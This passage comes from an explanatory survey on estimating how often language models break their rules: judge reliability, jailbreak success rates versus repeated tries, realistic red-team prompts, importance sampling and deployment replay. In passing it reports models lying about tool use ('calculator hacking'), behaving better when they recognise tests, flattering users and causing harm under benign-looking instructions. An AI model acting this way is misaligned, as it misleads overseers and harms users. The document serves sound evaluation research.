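If a developer uses one judge to guide the search and another for the final count, errors that only the first judge makes no longer inflate the result. This takes little extra work and is worth doing, but judges share many errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear match with the human ratings. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%.

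High agreement between judges can also be misleading. If two judges each flag 1% of replies at random, they agree on 98% of replies because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for the two random judges. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses three judges and a tiebreaker to confirm failures, describes the opposite case, in which most replies were failures and raw agreement could be high while kappa was close to zero.

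Checking with code is more reliable when the rule concerns an action or an exact format. If the shop's assistant could issue refunds, a program could check the payment records for unauthorised refunds.

The most reliable remedy is to have people confirm the violations, and they don't have to read every flagged reply. If the shop's employee reads 100 randomly chosen flagged replies from one method and confirms half, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. At $4 per reply, this check costs $400.

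The developer needs a separate sample for each method and target, because the share of correct flags varies. People confirmed 79 of the judge's 122 flags in the o3-mini test. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for harmless-looking instructions that lead computer-use agents to cause damage. These agents are models that operate a computer for a user. People confirmed 79.5% of 166 flagged cases. (The paper calls this the true positive rate, a term that normally means the share of real violations that a judge catches.)

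The average combines very different results from two sets of tests on Claude Opus 4.5, each with 30 starting prompts. In tasks on the operating system, the judge reported success for 93.3% of the starting prompts, but people confirmed success for only 56.7%. In tasks across several applications, the figures were 90.0% and 80.0%, so using the judge's figures alone would put the two sets in the wrong order.

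The employee should also read some replies that the judge passed. When people checked 50 agent runs that the judge had labelled harmless, they found that one was harmful. That is 2%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the count without reading every reply. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

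reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true violation rate, *t* is the share of violations that the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Solving for *a* gives (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). In the shop's test before the search, the judge's reported rate was 1.495%, so the corrected rate is 0.5%. But if *f* were 1.2% instead of 1%, the same reported rate would mean a true rate of only 0.3%. When violations are rare, the correction works only if the developer knows *f* very precisely.

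By the same formula, a judge can also make two equally safe models look different. Suppose both models break a rule half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies on one model, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other. The reported violation rates are then 60% and 46%.

Changing the judge doesn't always change a ranking, however. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for harmful social behaviour, such as flattery or pretending to be human. Judges from three companies ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96, although GPT-5.4 gave every model a violation rate 2 to 13 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 did. The rankings may have agreed so closely because every model answered the same prompts, and no search had adapted those prompts to a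 particular model.

### What a success rate measures

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, just as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates how a treatment would work for a wider group of patients. That quantity depends on the goals (the kinds of request the test is meant to represent), the criterion for success, and the conditions, which include the target's settings, what the attacker knows and how many tries it gets.

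Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable and both tests measure them validly. For example, comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate can't show that the first drug is better, however many patients take part.

The number of tries affects the reported success rate, as the length of a trial does. If each of 50 independent tries has a 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). One study could therefore report 2% and another 64% for the same method on the same target.

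Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison between two attacks in an earlier study of Llama 2. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request (eight replies under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words), while the second had only one. With 392 tries, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

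To find out what the settings contributed, they ran their own version of the experiment, sending 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 and collecting 49 replies to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings allowed more randomness.

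This happened because randomness spread the successes over more requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average, but over 49 tries a small chance often produces at least one success.

They also tested plain repetition on 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods. Sending each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a high temperature, succeeded for 83% of them. The original study had reported 88% for the best jailbreak, with about 50 tries, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. Still, a study that allows many tries should show that its method beats plain repetition.

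Many of those requests also weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering the ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. A model that answers a harmless question hasn't violated anything, so a high success rate on such requests is a poor measure of its safety.

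The number of tries also affects the comparison by Jones and colleagues. On operating-system tasks, their method succeeded for 72.5% of starting prompts, while two simpler methods had rates of 24.2% and 17.6%. But their method had up to ten tries per starting prompt, while the simpler methods' rates count single prompts. If each try had an independent 24.2% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed 94% of the time.

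The paper says all the methods had about 15 agent runs per task, but its figures suggest otherwise. About 30 of the 109 starting prompts failed, presumably after ten runs each, and each of the other 79 needed at least one run. That would make at least 379 runs for 14 tasks, or 27 per task. The new method may still be better, since the simpler methods' prompts tended to ask for the harm more openly, but we can't tell from these rates how much better.

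### A fair test of targeted generation

Suppose the shop's developer wants to know whether choosing later messages based on the assistant's replies finds more refund promises. The two methods being compared should differ only in whether they use those replies, so the developer has to keep the following the same.

| Keep the same | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| The assistant's version, instructions, filters and temperature | One method may face an easier target |
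| The rule and the goals | One method may be looking for easier violations |
| The model that writes the messages, and the topics and examples it starts with | A better writer or better examples may explain the gain |
| The total budget, including calls for searching and training | The targeted method gets extra tries that nobody counts |
| The counting rule, per message or per goal with equal tries | The same method can score 2% or 64% |
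| The final judge and the amount of human checking | One method may benefit more from false alarms |
| The standard for realistic messages | One method may succeed with messages that no customer would write |

The developer should mix the flagged replies from both methods so the employee doesn't know which method produced each one. The developer should also run each method several times.

If the search uses more compute per message, the developer could also give the unguided method more calls and report a second comparison at equal compute. If a goal counts as reached when any one of several tries succeeds, the test should include plain repetition as a third method.

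### Prompts that people might send

A search rewarded only for finding violations may produce messages unlike those customers write. This matters little if the developer is worried about people trying to cheat the shop, since they will send anything that works, however strange. But a violation triggered by a bizarre message is weak evidence that the assistant will mislead ordinary customers.

An early way to find more natural prompts was to reward the generator for writing probable text. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, used the reward

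α × *U*(reply) + ζ × *U*(prompt and reply) + γ × log *P*(prompt) / length

*U* is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is unsafe, and *P* is the probability that the target model would write the prompt. The weights α, ζ and γ set the balance. A higher γ gives more probable prompts but fewer unsafe replies.

The target was a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training, which continued ordinary Reddit conversations. The trained generator drew unsafe replies 39% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the best competing method and 2.6% for an untrained generator. Its prompts were somewhat less natural than the untrained generator's, with about 1.8 times the perplexity, but more natural by this measure than those of another trained attack.

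The same classifier guided the training and counted the successes, so the 39% may include classifier errors that the generator learned to exploit. Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of naturalness. A set of prompts written by people had a higher perplexity than the generated ones, so text that is probable under a model isn't necessarily text that people write. The realism score that Hu and colleagues later used is better in this respect because it relies on a model trained on real users' prompts.

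Jones and colleagues judged realism directly. Their method starts with an ordinary computer task and changes the instruction slightly. Three language models score the new instruction on six criteria, such as whether a user might plausibly write it, whether it has a safe interpretation and whether it avoids asking for the harm. If the score is too low, the generator rewrites the instruction before the agent receives it. The agent then carries out the instruction, and a record of its actions guides the next version.

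In one example, the user asked the agent to merge two spreadsheets on the desktop into one file and then clean up the desktop. Claude Opus 4.5 deleted the originals. Many people might give this instruction without expecting to lose their files.

Removing the realism check in a test with 30 starting prompts lowered the success rate from 76.7% to 50.0%. The average score for avoiding an explicit request for harm also fell, from about 84 to 42 out of 100. The agent may have found the more explicit instructions easier to recognise as dangerous. This was a small test, but it suggests that realistic prompts don't always lower the success rate.

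Judging realism is difficult. In a sample of evaluations, o4-mini accepted 92.0% of the instructions as benign, while Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32.8%. In about a third of the flagged cases that human readers rejected, at least one reader thought the instruction was unrealistic, wasn't benign, or effectively asked for the harm.

The researchers also reran 152 successful instructions five times each on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent caused harm in 57.6% of the runs, and 87.5% of the instructions led to harm at least once. If every instruction had the same 57.6% chance of causing harm per run, nearly 99% would have done so at least once, so some of the original successes were probably rare accidents or judge errors.

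Huang and colleagues started by searching WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for opening messages whose replies broke their rules on social behaviour. Their filters and manual checks left 322 messages from 1.4 million English conversations.

To get more qualifying messages, they used a language model to rewrite ones that had nearly qualified, making a violation more likely while keeping the topic and tone. They kept a rewrite only if it drew a violation from one of three older models and passed a check for naturalness, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ranked it alongside three real messages by how likely a person was to have written each. They discarded any rewrite that ranked last. The final set included 647 rewrites.

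Seven people then saw pairs of messages and tried to pick the real one. They were right 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed the check and 36% when it had failed. Guessing would give about 50%, so the readers seem to have noticed a difference and mistaken the rewrites for the human messages, though the researchers conclude that people can't tell the two apart. With only ten pairs in each survey, a few misleading pairs could explain much of this. The check made little difference to how natural people found the rewrites.

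A set of natural messages can still have an unnatural mix of topics. Casual small talk made up 48% of the real messages, while personal development made up 46% of the rewrites. Models that did well on one set generally did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.92, but the order of some models changed. GPT-4o had a slightly lower violation rate than Claude Opus 4.6 on real messages (34.8% against 36.8%), but a much higher rate than Claude on rewrites (42.2% against 28.1%).

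Small changes in wording can also affect the verdict. Huang and colleagues reworded 18 of the real messages three times each, keeping the meaning almost the same, and sent them to six models. The verdict changed in 22% of the comparisons, about equally often in each direction. Some of these changes probably reflect ordinary variation between replies to the same message. A developer who finds a realistic violating input should therefore test several rewordings, each more than once, before deciding how serious the weakness is.

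## Can targeted tests show how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use?

In the shop's follow-up test, every message mentioned an earlier agreement with staff, and 10% of them led to a refund promise. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often customers mention such an agreement. If one customer in 1,000 does, this weakness leads to a promise in 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% of real conversations, a thousandth of the rate in the test.

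The yield of any targeted method doesn't by itself show how often the target breaks its rules in ordinary use, because the method raises the yield by changing the mix of prompts. The yield then depends on how well the search works as well as on how the target behaves, so a better search would raise it even if the target stayed the same. To learn the rate in ordinary use, a developer needs prompts from the deployment distribution (the mix that the target receives from its users) or a way to correct for the difference.

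### What a clean test on realistic prompts can say

If the developer sends *n* realistic messages and finds no violations, the earlier rule of thumb lets them be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule works because the chance of finding no violations at a true rate of *p* is roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3.

After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 300 violations in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean tests, or $60,000 at the shop's price of 2 cents per message.

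The limit also assumes that the judge catches every violation and that the test messages are a random sample of what customers send. If the judge catches only 80% of violations, the limit after 10,000 tests with no detected violations is 375 violations per million uses.

### Correcting for the search

Importance sampling lets a developer draw prompts from a targeted generator and still estimate the rate in ordinary use. Let *u*(*x*) be the probability that a user sends prompt *x*, *g*(*x*) the probability that the generator writes it, and *v*(*x*) the chance that it draws a violation. The rate in use is the sum of *u*(*x*) × *v*(*x*) over all prompts. Multiplying and dividing each term by *g*(*x*) gives

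rate in use = sum of *g*(*x*) × [*u*(*x*) / *g*(*x*)] × *v*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over prompts from the generator, with each violation weighted by *u*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). To estimate it, the developer adds up the violations' weights and divides by the total number of prompts drawn.

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 prompts, 100 of them lead to violations, and each of those 100 is 10,000 times as likely to come from the generator as from a user. Each violation then gets a weight of 0.0001. The estimated violation rate in ordinary use is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, even though 10% of the targeted prompts led to violations. Because the weights are equal, the margin of error is about a fifth of the estimate. An unguided test would need about 10 million realistic prompts to find 100 violations and match that precision.

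Engineers have used this approach to test self-driving cars. Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that an ordinary simulation is almost entirely uneventful driving. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, after removing uneventful moments from the training data. They then weighted the results by how likely each manoeuvre is in real traffic, which gave an unbiased estimate of the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation.

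That worked because recordings of real traffic show how often drivers make each manoeuvre. But nobody knows the probability that a customer will write one particular 40-word message. The developer could train a language model on old customer messages and use its probabilities, but small errors in the word probabilities multiply. If the model's probability for each of the 40 words is 10% too high, the weight will be too high by a factor of 1.1^40, or about 45.

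Importance sampling also fails when the generator never writes some of the prompts that cause violations in use, because no weight can correct for a violation that isn't in the sample. If the generator writes such prompts very rarely, the estimate is right on average, but almost no single test comes close to the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 2 in 100,000, half of it from the weakness in the example above and half from a second weakness that the generator triggers once in 100,000 draws. About 99% of tests with 1,000 draws will miss the second weakness and give half the true rate. The remaining 1% will include one such violation, with a weight of 1, and give a rate about 50 times too high.

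### Estimating very rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried importance sampling on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text, such as scrambled Python code, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, which ranged from one in 100,000 inputs to one in a billion. They then limited each method to 65,536 model calls, so few that plain sampling would almost always have found nothing.

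The best methods searched for inputs that produced the token and weighted the results. One adapted an existing algorithm for finding jailbreaks, and Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used for estimation if the tester can compute the weights. They could compute the weights because they had built the input distribution themselves, drawing each token independently with a known probability, but there is no such formula for the probability of a real user's message.

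They also tried to estimate rates without finding any input that produced the token. One method recorded the model's internal activations, split each record into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,536 records into more than 4 billion combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

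*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that search often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens, so its estimate is zero. Recombination avoids this problem. The paper's own method, which also works on activations, breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, if a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of six thresholds, the event's probability is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer that bias.

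A tester can also fix the prompt and estimate how often the target's replies break a rule. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) changed the target's activations to make it more likely to answer harmful requests. They drew replies from this altered version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With the prompt fixed, these weights are easy to compute because both probabilities come from models. On five open models, the estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times as many replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

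They also sent Llama 3.1 8B each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. The judge flagged at least one reply to 74.0% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when the model answered each request once and always chose the most probable word. The 74.0% may be much too high, because a single false alarm among 10,000 replies is enough to count a request. The judge was a version of StrongREJECT, and people rejected most of its flags in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

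A rate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the rate for other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful reply about once in 8 million tries. For the most effective rewording, the estimate was 28%. A developer who wants a rate for ordinary use has to average over the wordings people use.

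Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events on two small models, with independent estimates of the true probabilities for comparison. They trained the altered version by adjusting the model's weights. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as the appearance of a particular token, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 replies per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Despite that large error, a developer could still distinguish a failure that happens once in 10 million replies from one that happens once in 10,000.

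Other methods use the altered version less or not at all. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the target and regularly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a violation. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method that mixes the target with a second model and extrapolates from the mixtures. A commenter on that post shows how it could miss a kind of failure. Suppose the target sometimes calls users "numbskull" and sometimes "buffoon", but the second model has only learned to say "numbskull". Mixing in more of the second model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolated rate omits the cases where the target says "buffoon".

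### Propensity bounds

Transluce's technique for rewarding a generator before the target misbehaves also comes from importance sampling. Transluce's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes the technique as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet criteria written in plain language. The lab calls this the propensity bound.

To see why the propensity bound is a lower bound, suppose for simplicity that a second model writes only violating replies. Importance sampling estimates the target's violation rate for a prompt by averaging the ratio *P*(target)/*P*(second model) over those replies. The propensity bound averages the logarithm of this ratio instead, and exponentiating that average can never give more than the ordinary average of the ratio.

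Suppose the second model gives only two violating replies, each half the time, and the target would give one once in 10,000 tries and the other once in a million. Dividing the target's probabilities by one-half gives ratios of 0.0002 and 0.000002. Their average is 0.000101, exactly the target's probability of giving either reply. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.00002, about a fifth of that. This bound is less accurate in this example, but a single enormous ratio affects it much less, which is useful in training.

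A high bound shows that the target is prone to a behaviour when it receives the generator's prompts. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann says this doesn't show how likely such situations are in the real world, and suggests measuring the behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample

A developer may be able to test only 1,000 prompts but want to know what will happen after 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, makes such forecasts using each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that seem to draw only refusals still have a small chance of producing the behaviour, and the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows fairly predictably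 with the size of the set.

The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample, converts each *p* to −log(−log *p*), fits a straight line to the results against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extends the line to make the forecast. Every tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies −log *p* for the most dangerous prompt by the same fraction. In this invented example, the fraction is two thirds, and the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

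| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ of the highest elicitation probability | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The researchers had a model write requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give a developer false confidence. This method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

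Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled many replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. In about three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

Forecasts can also help a developer choose between a cheap prompt generator and a better but more expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time about which would find the more dangerous prompt on the same budget, compared with 54% for always picking the generator that won more often. When the two generators' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

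Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their more efficient estimates. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the most dangerous ones among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same mix as the sample. A sample of generated requests for dangerous instructions can predict how a model will respond to more such requests, but not what ordinary customers will experience. Jones and colleagues also warn against using an optimised search in place of a forecast, because the search can find failures too rare ever to come up in use and miss failures that do come up.

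### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI does not need weights because it tests new models on real users' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a model judge checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for ordinary use. After the release, the researchers run the same judge on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

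OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts made by replaying conversations were wrong by a median factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. It also compares them with forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts chosen because they had drawn misbehaviour from earlier models. In 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times, barely better than chance. This is the most direct evidence that prompts selected for causing failures are a poor guide to rates in ordinary use.

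The results were weaker against a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. That forecast did about as well overall, and replaying conversations beat it on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Replaying did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So the method helps most when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer doesn't know in advance when that will be.

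The forecast for GPT-5.4 was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the test set-up differed from the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error for any kind of violation would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the actual rates, but the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the model's release.

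A close match between forecast and outcome doesn't prove that either rate is correct, because the same judge was used to measure both. If the judge misses half the violations both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

Another advantage of real conversations over synthetic prompts is that a model is less likely to mistake them for tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for six groups of traditional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, synthetic prompts will understate its violation rate, however many are used.

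Replaying conversations can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages and says red teaming remains necessary for rarer failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data, so it may miss failures specific to those groups.

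Outside testers, who can't see private conversations, can replay public ones instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict how often three GPT-5 models would misbehave. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about 3 on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools, presumably because few people used chatbots as agents when WildChat was collected.

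Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes synthetic conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. A targeted test may therefore rank models correctly even though the share of violations it finds is far from the rate in ordinary use. The researchers don't know why the rankings agree. Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and serious ones.

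### Finding a failure, then measuring it

A targeted search can show that a failure exists, but estimating how common it is takes realistic prompts or reliable weights to correct for how the prompts were chosen. For WeirdChat, Chowdhury and colleagues used automated searches to collect unexpected behaviour from six open models. In one conversation, a user asks for a ritual to seal a promise with a friend, and Nemotron 3 Ultra guides the user through self-harm. A developer can start fixing that failure after seeing it once, but needs to know how common each failure is to decide which of 50 to fix first or whether a model is safe enough to release.

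The shop's developer can combine the two kinds of test. In the follow-up test, 10% of messages about an earlier agreement led to a promise. The developer now has a model sort 10,000 old customer messages and finds that 12 of them, or 0.12%, mention an agreement. This weakness should therefore lead to a promise in about 0.012% of conversations. Replaying the 10,000 messages once would produce only about one such promise on average, far too few to estimate the rate reliably.

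This calculation is importance sampling with kinds of message in place of individual messages, so the developer doesn't need to know the probability of an exact wording. It assumes that customers' messages about agreements draw promises as often as the generated ones do. The developer can check this assumption by sending the 12 real messages 50 times each, which costs $12. The estimate also leaves out every weakness that the search missed, so the assistant's total rate of promises may be higher. If the developer replays all 10,000 messages and finds no promises, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 0.03% for the total rate.
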